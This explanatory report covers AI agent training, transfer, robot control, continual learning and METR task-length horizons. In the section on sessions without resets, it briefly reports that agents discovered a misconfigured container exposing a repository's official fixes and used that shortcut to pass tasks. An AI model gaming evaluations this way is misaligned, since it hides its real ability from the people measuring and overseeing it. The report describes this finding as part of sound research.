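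The result depends heavily on the program that runs the model. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that Astra got the score in the title with OpenAI's own program, and scored 62.7% with the standard program that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. The games are also small environments with definite rules, which suit a model that has practised a lot of programming. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that models can only do what they have practised.

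### Experiments on transfer

Skills transfer most easily to new tasks in a familiar setting. Chen and colleagues trained an agent on only 72 AppWorld tasks, then tested it on two sets of new ones. The harder set needed longer sequences of actions and included apps the agent had never used. Training raised success from 39.2% to 71.3% on the ordinary set and from 21.0% to 45.7% on the harder one. The gain on the harder set was about three-quarters as large, so most of what the agent had learned was useful with new apps too. This makes sense because reading an app's documentation before using it helps with any app.

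When the researchers instead trained the same model to imitate correct solutions to the training tasks, its success rate on the ordinary set fell to 6.2%. The RL agent kept finding different solutions, even late in training. In 100 attempts at one task, it succeeded 98 times with 94 different sequences of actions. Chen and colleagues think this variety kept it from memorising the few tasks it trained on.

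The new apps still had the same kind of documentation as the old ones, and the agent ran code in the same way. The *AgentGym-RL* experiments covered a wider range of environments, but tested each skill in the environment where the agent had practised it. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.5% to 50.5% in a simulated science laboratory and from 42% to 91% in a crafting game. On WebArena's websites, the score rose only from 9.8% to 26.0%. Outcome training evidently worked much better in worlds with clear rules, but these results can't show whether training in the crafting game would make an agent better at shopping online.

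Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested exactly that. They trained copies of a model in one environment each and then tested every copy in all five. The environments were a shopping site, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a household described in text, and a grid world in which the agent follows instructions. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points, were:

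| Practised in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best of the other four | Worst of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | +57.9 | +4.7 | +12.2 (grid world) | −2.4 (household) |
| Search | +14.9 | +5.9 | +18.5 (shopping) | −9.8 (household) |
| Crafting | +47.3 | +6.7 | +11.0 (grid world) | +1.0 (search) |
| Household | +65.4 | +3.1 | +5.9 (grid world) | −1.6 (search) |
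| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 | +5.6 (crafting) | −18.3 (shopping) |

An agent gained 41 points on average in the environment where it had practised and 3.4 points in others. Skill carried over very well within one environment. An agent that practised only on the easier shopping tasks went from 17.4% to 77.5% on the harder ones.

Practice at searching helped with shopping because both require good queries. The untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the important details. Practice in the grid world made shopping harder. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list and then struggled to choose valid actions on the shopping site.

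The experiment used small models with practice in one environment, so it doesn't test what thousands of environments would do for a large one. Forgetting didn't seem to be a serious obstacle to adding environments. An agent that learned shopping and then crafting kept almost all of its shopping skill, and training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them, although the household and search skills faded more than the others.

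Developers may also be able to improve transfer by choosing better training environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that the best predictors of transfer were how much information the agent had to process at each step and how much planning the tasks needed, while realism mattered less. Practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more in the simulated science laboratory than practice in the more realistic household did. Giving the agent more information to sort through also improved transfer. If these results hold for larger models, developers won't need to build a faithful copy of every workplace.

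Pretraining also seems to limit transfer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, and very little for abstract logic problems, which are not. This fits the evidence that outcome training mostly selects and combines skills learned in pretraining. This pattern would be encouraging for law and business, since people have written a great deal about both. But practice has not yet made even the best models generally competent at office work. None of the six models that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

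### A language model controlling a robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (autumn 2026) tested general language models on controlling a body, which seems very different from writing code. The body was a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

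GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded every time at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal, which every model did every time. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks, which included chess, pouring water and carrying a box to a shelf. No model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine, and together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes.

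General models have also done well with real robots. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a pair of robot arms, trying each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model could spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second on an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots, though most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

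The humanoid test wasn't designed to show whether practice at programming and computer use has carried over to physical work. It may well have, as optimists would have predicted.

GPT-6.2 Astra may have practised with robots. OpenAI doesn't publish its list of training tasks, but it employs robotics researchers. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes one of them setting up the earlier Astra with a cheap robot arm and having it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. If OpenAI's training included robot simulations, the doubling in two months would be ordinary improvement through practice.

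The models also moved the robot by writing and running code, using the same kind of software that they use for programming, so the test drew on the skill they had practised most. The difficulty of the task also depends on how much the robot's controls did for them. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already knew how to move. A success rate of 61% is therefore more impressive if the model worked out how to balance than if it told a controller where to walk.

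Even if OpenAI never trained the model on robots, pretraining could explain much of the result, because the internet contains robotics textbooks, control code and descriptions of how to load a dishwasher. Measuring what outcome training added would require testing the model from before RL on the same robot, with the same practice episodes. Repeating the test after RL on programming alone, and again after adding computer use, would also help. Only OpenAI could run these comparisons.

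## Learning from results after deployment

In the humanoid test, each model could keep notes and code from its practice episodes, so it could learn about the robot without changing its weights. Employers similarly want an agent to learn, after a month at a company, which customers pay late, which software tests fail even when the code is correct, and which of its own habits annoy people. Developers can keep such lessons in the model's input, store them as notes, or train them into the weights. So far, methods that learn quickly from a few events have trouble building lasting expertise, while training the weights takes far more events than one job provides.

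### What a session can hold

A language model can learn a lot from its input alone. For example, it can start writing programs in a programming language it has never seen if it is given the manual. Researchers call this in-context learning because all the text the model currently has as input is called its context.

As the model reads, each layer calculates lists of numbers called keys and values for every token and stores them in temporary memory. To choose the next token, the network compares its current position with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. A rule it read 50,000 tokens ago can therefore affect what it writes now. The software discards the keys and values when the session ends.

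In a note to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel compared the size of this memory with that of the weights, using Meta's Llama 3 70B. The model has 80 layers. For each token, every layer stores eight keys and eight values, each made up of 128 numbers that take 2 bytes apiece:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token

Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, on 15 trillion tokens:

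70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens = 0.075 bits per token

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, context takes up about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do.

Patel uses the comparison to argue that in-context learning scales badly, and it is convincing on this point. A million tokens of context need about 330 GB, more than twice the 140 GB the weights take up. An agent that read a million tokens every working day for six months would accumulate about 41,000 GB, and each user's agent would need its own storage.

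The ratio is a poor measure of how much a model learns. The network calculates the keys and values from the text, so they can't contain more information about the session than the text itself. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Context therefore holds at most about 230 times as much information per token as the weights. The rest of the 320 KB is intermediate results, stored so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again.

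The figure of 0.075 bits per token is low because the weights were trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it doesn't limit what they could learn from one session. A developer who retrained them on one agent's week of work would have the same 140 GB for a few million tokens. The hard part is finding a training method that makes the right changes after a few examples. Patel himself doubts that the network's architecture is the main obstacle, and points to existing methods for shrinking the stored keys and values.

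The evidence is mixed on whether models are getting better at learning within a session. When Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started out better. Epoch AI found no evidence that models had improved over the year at learning as they played. However, GPT-6 Astra's strong results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence of improvement. The improvement may have come after the models Epoch AI compared, since Astra is newer, or it may be limited to small games.

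### Sessions that nobody resets

An agent's history can affect its work long before storage runs out. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran agents through two existing sets of tasks without resetting them after each task. In GAIA2, the agent is a personal assistant on a simulated phone and does up to 20 tasks in one session. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes up to 40 problems from the same code repository. The agent's conversation and its own files carry over from one task to the next. The researchers compared each result with the same model's result on the same task in a fresh session.

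The agents could keep up to 200,000 tokens of context, and software summarised older history as they approached the limit. On average across the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with a history as without one, while a history lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate by 5.9 percentage points. Reliability fell more than average success rates did. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

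The agents learned from their earlier tasks, mainly how to save effort. They wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task. In the code repositories, they opened about a quarter to a third fewer files because they already knew where things were. On the phone, they wrote scripts and reused them in later tasks. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and the agents reused it without checking whether there were more. Runs with a fixed limit of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The limit may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that forgets to check one thing may make other mistakes too.

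More context made the coding results worse. When Froger and colleagues raised the context limit to a million tokens, success on SWE-Bench Pro fell below the fresh-session rate by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. But with a limit of only 32,000 tokens on the phone tasks, the agents lost useful details each time the software summarised their history, and two of the models did extra work to recover them.

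Outcome training can teach a model to handle its history better. Froger and colleagues let a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, build up a history of about 100,000 tokens, in which it failed roughly three-quarters of its tasks. They then had it make eight separate attempts at the next six tasks in a row. The reward for each task was 85% its own result and 15% the average result of the tasks that followed, so leaving a misleading file behind reduced the reward. All the training tasks were personal-assistant tasks. The researchers then tested the model on coding:

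| Further training | Success in a fresh session | Success in a continuing session | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks in fresh sessions | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Six tasks in a row, starting fresh | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

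Ordinary outcome training didn't help in continuing sessions. Practising with a long history brought most of the improvement, and practising on a row of tasks mainly made the model more efficient. The fully trained model also ran tests more than twice as often in continuing sessions as the original did. It had learned to manage its history on one kind of work and did so on another, which is a good example of transfer. However, Froger and colleagues trained only one fairly small model, and experience still lowered its score. Their tasks were also written to be solved separately, so experience was less useful than it would be in most jobs.

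When experience did offer something valuable, agents learned quickly. In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, a badly configured container let agents read the repository's hidden history, which contained the official fixes. The agents discovered this during the early tasks, and by the third task they were succeeding every time. In fresh sessions, no agent used the trick, because each reset erased what the agent had discovered. Agents that learn better after deployment would also be better at remembering shortcuts like this one.

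### Stored notes

Text takes far less storage than keys and values. The six months of reading in the earlier example would come to about 500 MB of text, which fits on any phone. A model can't take all of it as input, so an agent that stores its lessons as notes has to find the relevant ones when it needs them.

*CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind, from the Allen Institute for AI. The agent kept notes while repeating experiments in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. It scored 23 percentage points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its attempts. The notes also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks.

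Patel doubts that notes can build skills. He imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another beginner. No number of such notes will produce a good player. The analogy fits skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging whether a design looks right. It fits office work less well, because much of what a new employee must learn is explicit, such as who approves refunds. An agent's notes can also include working programs, which carry out a skill as well as describing it.

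Notes help only if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, tested this by building two kinds of task sequence. In one, they arranged for solutions to earlier tasks to be useful in later ones. The other was an ordinary sequence that offered no such guarantee. Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a listing of published scores, gives the average accuracy on coding tasks for agents with different memory systems:

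| Memory system | Sequence with reusable solutions | Ordinary sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| MemProbe | 66.7% | 43.1% |
| ExpRAG | 62.5% | 39.6% |
| ReMem | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| DC-RS | 48.6% | 35.4% |
| LangMem | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| Mem0 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| AWM | 39.6% | 44.5% |

Shu and colleagues designed the best system, which stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable. It raised accuracy by 22 points when there was something to reuse. In the ordinary sequence, every memory system did worse than no memory, by up to 9 points. An agent may follow a lesson it retrieves even when the lesson is irrelevant.

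The pattern was similar but weaker in an ordinary sequence of ScienceWorld tasks. According to Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*, an agent without memory succeeded 64.4% of the time, while agents with memory succeeded between 58.9% and 66.7% of the time.

Shu and colleagues also sent agents through the coding tasks a second time. The best accuracy among all the systems fell slightly, from 66.7% on the first pass to 64.6% on the second, whereas a person repeating the same exercises would usually improve. Because these are only the top scores, they don't show how much any single agent forgot.

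Results are somewhat more hopeful for longer series of related tasks. *ContinualSkillBench*, from August 2026, has five fields with 100 connected tasks each, ordered by difficulty. Agents generally performed better when they worked through the tasks in sequence, but the size of the gain varied a lot between models and fields.

### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning from them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks that depend on facts no model could know from pretraining. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused.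 Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and reformat some columns, so the agent has to recognise that part of what it learned is out of date.

The other tasks involve a codebase, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Asawa and colleagues ran every system both with and without its earlier experience, and calculated:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

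Suppose an agent saves 20% of its queries without experience and 60% with it. If the maximum is 100%, it has improved by 40 of the 80 available percentage points, so its normalised gain is 50%.

The average gains across the six fields were much smaller than that:

| Model | Full history in context | Notes kept by the model | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code: 23.9% |
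| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0: 20.2%; Codex: 14.6%; ACE: 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Keeping the whole history usually worked at least as well as a special memory system. ACE, which revises a written playbook after every task, gained less than half as much as plain GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much to run. Mem0, which looks up the ten most relevant memories at each step, did as well as the full history. Gemini, however, did slightly better with notes. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the margin of error for plain GPT-5.4 was 9 points either way.

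Improvement also varied widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Claude Code achieved 65% of the available improvement in sales forecasting and 44% in the database task. The overall leader, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, improved very little at poker, on the codebase or in the outbreak studies, where coincidences in the data apparently misled it. Agents seem able to learn the layout of a database from experience, but they are much worse at working out which of several plausible causes explains a result, which is a large part of what people learn at work.

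Asawa and colleagues measured forgetting by how well agents did on the first problem after each change in a task, before they had any feedback about the new situation. Plain GPT-5.4 and ACE improved with experience while the situation stayed the same, but that experience helped them very little on the first problem after a change. Sonnet with a notepad carried over more of what it had learned but adapted more slowly. Agents also tended to keep mistaken early beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

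By late 2026, developers had released stronger models than any of these, so the levels are probably out of date. The benchmark's longest series has 90 problems, far fewer than six months of work would involve. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that changes its weights, so their results don't show whether changing weights would work better.

### Retraining on what users do

Companies already change some models' weights in response to live use. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion, and this response becomes the reward. Cursor gathers responses from all its users, updates the model by policy gradient, deploys the new version and starts again. When it described the method in September 2025, one round took about two hours.

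In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earned 0.75, a rejected one earned −0.25, and staying silent earned nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. It learns from the responses which suggestions are annoying, so nobody has to specify them.

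Cursor trains its model on outcomes in a real environment, and it needs no resets because other users replace repeated attempts. According to Patel, the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. At that rate, Cursor receives the roughly 3,200 cases needed to tell a 55% success rate from a 50% one in less than a second. An agent that handled 20 complaints a day for one company would need 160 working days to learn as much, if the complaints were all comparable.

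The method therefore suits lessons that millions of users have in common. It can't teach a model how a particular company works, because there is too little data about any one company. The reward also arrives within seconds and measures only whether the programmer liked the edit, so the model can still receive 0.75 for an edit that causes a crash a month later.

Patel calls it a waste that developers learn so little from deployment. He estimates that a laboratory uses 30% to 50% of its computing to serve users, and almost none of that work improves the model. Yet deployment is where people use a model on the problems they actually have, and where it makes the mistakes that matter to them.

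### Turning a session into weights

On-policy self-distillation is a way for a model to learn from a single session. The same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher has extra information in its context, such as the record of a long session. The student learns to imitate the teacher, much as a small model learns to imitate a stronger one in ordinary distillation. "On-policy" means that the student generates the text it is trained on.

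In AI Engineer's write-up of his talk, AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), Ronak Malde, who founded a company that sells such training, describes how it works. The student attempts a task without the extra information. The trainer then runs the teacher over the student's attempt and records the probability that it gives every possible next token at each position. Finally, the trainer adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, by reducing:

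loss = average over positions of [ − sum over possible tokens of q × log p ]

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's.

Suppose an agent has spent a week on a project and learned that its tests run only with the command "make test". Without that history, the model might give "npm" a probability of 70% and "make" 5% when it starts to write the command. With the history, it might give "make" 90%. Training raises the probability of "make" at that position for the student, which is the model without the history. At most other positions, the history makes little difference to the probabilities, so training changes the model very little.

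With this method, the agent needs only one attempt, so nobody has to reset the environment. It also needs no score, and it gets a training signal at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for the whole attempt. Patel adds that the method is better than training the model to predict the transcript of a session. People don't get better at a job by memorising every conversation they had there, and a model that did so might overwrite other knowledge.

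The method has trouble with long tasks, however. Malde reports that training became unstable for a 120-billion-parameter model when attempts involved 50 to 100 tool calls. The student drifted away from what the teacher would have done, and as the teacher kept correcting it, the student learned to write "wait" and "but" more and more often instead of making progress. His company reduced the problem by giving less weight to steps where the student and teacher differed greatly.

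The student can also learn to act as if it had information it lacks. In Malde's example, a user can't log in because a token has expired. If the hint given to the teacher includes this, the student may learn to blame expired tokens without investigating. The company has another model rewrite the hint so that it only suggests checking the logs. With these changes, Malde says, the 120-billion-parameter model outperformed ordinary RL on office tasks that often take more than 100 tool calls. He gives no scores in the talk and has a commercial interest in the method.

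A more basic limitation is that the teacher must have learned the right lesson. If an agent has wrongly concluded from experience that the company has 130 contacts, self-distillation will build that mistake into the weights, where it is harder to find than in a script. Someone would still have to judge which sessions are worth learning from. Malde's company also updates its models in batches, after collecting users' sessions, and he described learning in real time as still far off.

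### Practice in self-made simulations

Patel also suggests that agents could learn more from a small amount of experience by practising in simulations they build themselves, which he calls dreaming. After a week at a company, an agent would write training environments based on what it had seen, try different approaches in them, and update its weights using the ones that worked.

His precedent is EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person with the same amount of practice. It does this by simulating dozens of continuations for every step in the real game. Whether it learns more efficiently than a person depends on whether those simulations count as experience.

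An Atari game is much easier to simulate than a company. Suppose an agent has watched 30 sales negotiations and builds simulated customers from them. If it wrongly believes that customers always agree after a second discount, its simulated customers will always agree then, and 10,000 rehearsals will teach it to offer a second discount every time. More rehearsals would make it more confident but give it no new information about real customers. Simulations should therefore be useful first where an agent can check them against the real thing, as with a copy of the company's software. Patel presents the idea as speculative.

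### Whether the weights have to change

The RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for learning after deployment in *The Era of Experience* (2025). They thought AI was approaching the limits of what it could learn from human data, and that future agents would learn mainly from their own actions. Such an agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Its rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a user's sleep or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of its answers. One of their examples was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through RL.

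AlphaProof supports only part of Silver and Sutton's case. It could attempt each problem as many times as needed, and software could check every proof. A health assistant can't repeat the same month with different advice, and a user's sleep can improve or worsen for many reasons besides the advice. Silver and Sutton describe what such an agent should learn from, but no experiment so far shows that an agent can learn efficiently from a single, unrepeatable series of results with many possible causes.

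Sutton raised a deeper objection in an interview with Patel in September 2025. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, the model has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens can count as a success or a failure, and it has no basis for correcting itself. Outcome training answers part of this objection, since a model rewarded for working code has a goal it can fail to reach. But the reward usually stops when training does. Although a deployed agent may notice that its plan has failed and try another, the failure won't change its weights, so the objection still applies to lasting learning after deployment.

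Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that developers were paying for environments that taught models to use Excel and web browsers. He argued that this would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that general AI was not close if they weren't. People are valuable at work because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job.

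He illustrated this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. The researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that they could easily train a model for it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each task would take more work than it saved.

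There are some good replies to Patel. Developers may find it cheaper to teach common tools once than to have every agent learn them at work. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is particular to one company. A model might also learn the macrophage task from a few dozen labelled slides in its input, with no training pipeline. And the choice Patel offers leaves out a middle course, in which developers train agents until they are competent enough to start learning at work. He adopts this position himself in his 2026 article.

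Another reply is that outcome training only has to produce a good AI researcher, which could then invent a better way to learn. Patel found it very implausible that models without a child's ability to learn would discover what people had sought for most of a century. The mathematical proofs of 2026 weaken his answer, because models that also lacked this ability solved problems people had failed to solve for decades. A proof checker can't verify a new learning method, but researchers can test the method on benchmarks such as the one Asawa and colleagues built.

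According to Patel, the laboratories reply that long context will make changes to the weights unnecessary. The experiments give this mixed support. Keeping the full history was among the best methods in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, and training on long histories removed most of the harm that Froger and colleagues found. But a larger context window alone made all three leading models worse at coding, and nobody has tested an agent on anything like six months of history. Long context may well be enough for a job that lasts a few weeks and depends on explicit facts. Longer jobs seem to need some form of compression, which notes might provide without changing the weights.

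Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did, and to take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a lot from their clients, but the millionth would rarely see anything new. If the copies pooled what they learned, they could still improve much faster than any one employee.

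Continual learning may also matter less for general AI than Patel thinks. An argument from late 2025 is that pretraining gives a model broad but fairly shallow abilities, while outcome training gives it very strong ones in fields where people have built environments. General AI would need the strength of outcome training across the breadth of pretraining. An agent that only picks up the facts and habits of a particular workplace would be more useful and attract more investment, but it would still lack strong skills in fields without environments. The exception is a system that sets up its own outcome training whenever it needs a new skill. Dreaming would be such a system, and its success would depend largely on whether agents can build simulations accurate enough to learn from.

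## The length of task agents can finish and how fast it is growing

The last premise in the scaling argument is that the recent pace of progress will continue. The most widely used measure of it is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so the horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

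Task length in human hours is easier to interpret than most test scores. An employer can't easily tell what has changed when a model's benchmark score rises from 60% to 70%, but can give the model different work when it progresses from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take three days.

### How METR estimates a horizon

For most of 2026, METR used 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

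METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

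These professionals start without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Next, METR has the model attempt every task six times and checks the runs for cheating. It fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success p on a task that takes people t minutes:

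log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂ t

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. Stronger models have a higher α, and β is the amount by which the natural logarithm of the odds falls each time tasks get twice as long. At the 50% horizon, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. At the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39. Solving for t gives:

50% horizon = 2^(α / β) minutes

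80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39) / β) minutes

For example, METR's first figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as relayed on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These imply that α is about 4.0 and β about 0.565, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.57. An eight-hour task is 1.8 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing it.

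That percentage mostly reflects differences between tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months per doubling to 3.6

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.), which found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones. METR calculated that if the trend continued, models would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

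In January 2026, METR replaced some of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. METR then tested 14 models again. Horizons for some of them, in minutes, were:

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
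| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

More than half of the tasks in version 1.1 were new or revised. The new tasks lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones', so growth looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR hadn't retested its earliest models. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

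Within months, the new tasks were also nearly too easy to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, because there were few long tasks and METR had often estimated how long they take people instead of timing them. In May, METR added a version of Claude Mythos to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

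METR's next update, in November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

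A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, while a doubling every seven months slightly more than triples it. The rise from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The 3.6 and 4.2 month figures can both be right, because a trend fitted to many models may not match its endpoints exactly and the tasks changed in between. The data aren't precise enough to support a forecast that depends on the difference between them.

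### Tasks that need judgement

The 27-hour horizon covers work that METR can check. METR also gave models AI research tasks where good judgement matters and nobody can quickly confirm the answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

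Models are getting better at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But a change in verbal grades can't be turned into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

We would expect this gap if outcome training drives much of the progress, because no program can score how much researchers would learn from a proposed evaluation. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' title refers to capabilities that are "getting harder to measure", and judgement is harder to measure and train than coding because a program can't score it.

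Other evidence suggests that progress is fastest in the areas where developers have applied the most outcome training. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but it did not find the same speed-up on WeirdML V2. That test gives models no external tools, a setup that recent RL has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest speed-up.

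Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other benchmarks and uses a different method to estimate horizons for Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons grew at similar rates in most fields. In some fields, such as understanding videos, the time humans took on a task poorly predicted whether models succeeded. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If agents' horizon in some kind of work were a hundredth of their horizon in software, they would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is about two years if both horizons double every 3.6 months.

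### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would be satisfied with an agent that fails half the time. Tasks must be shorter for an agent to be dependable, and how much shorter depends on how its failures arise.

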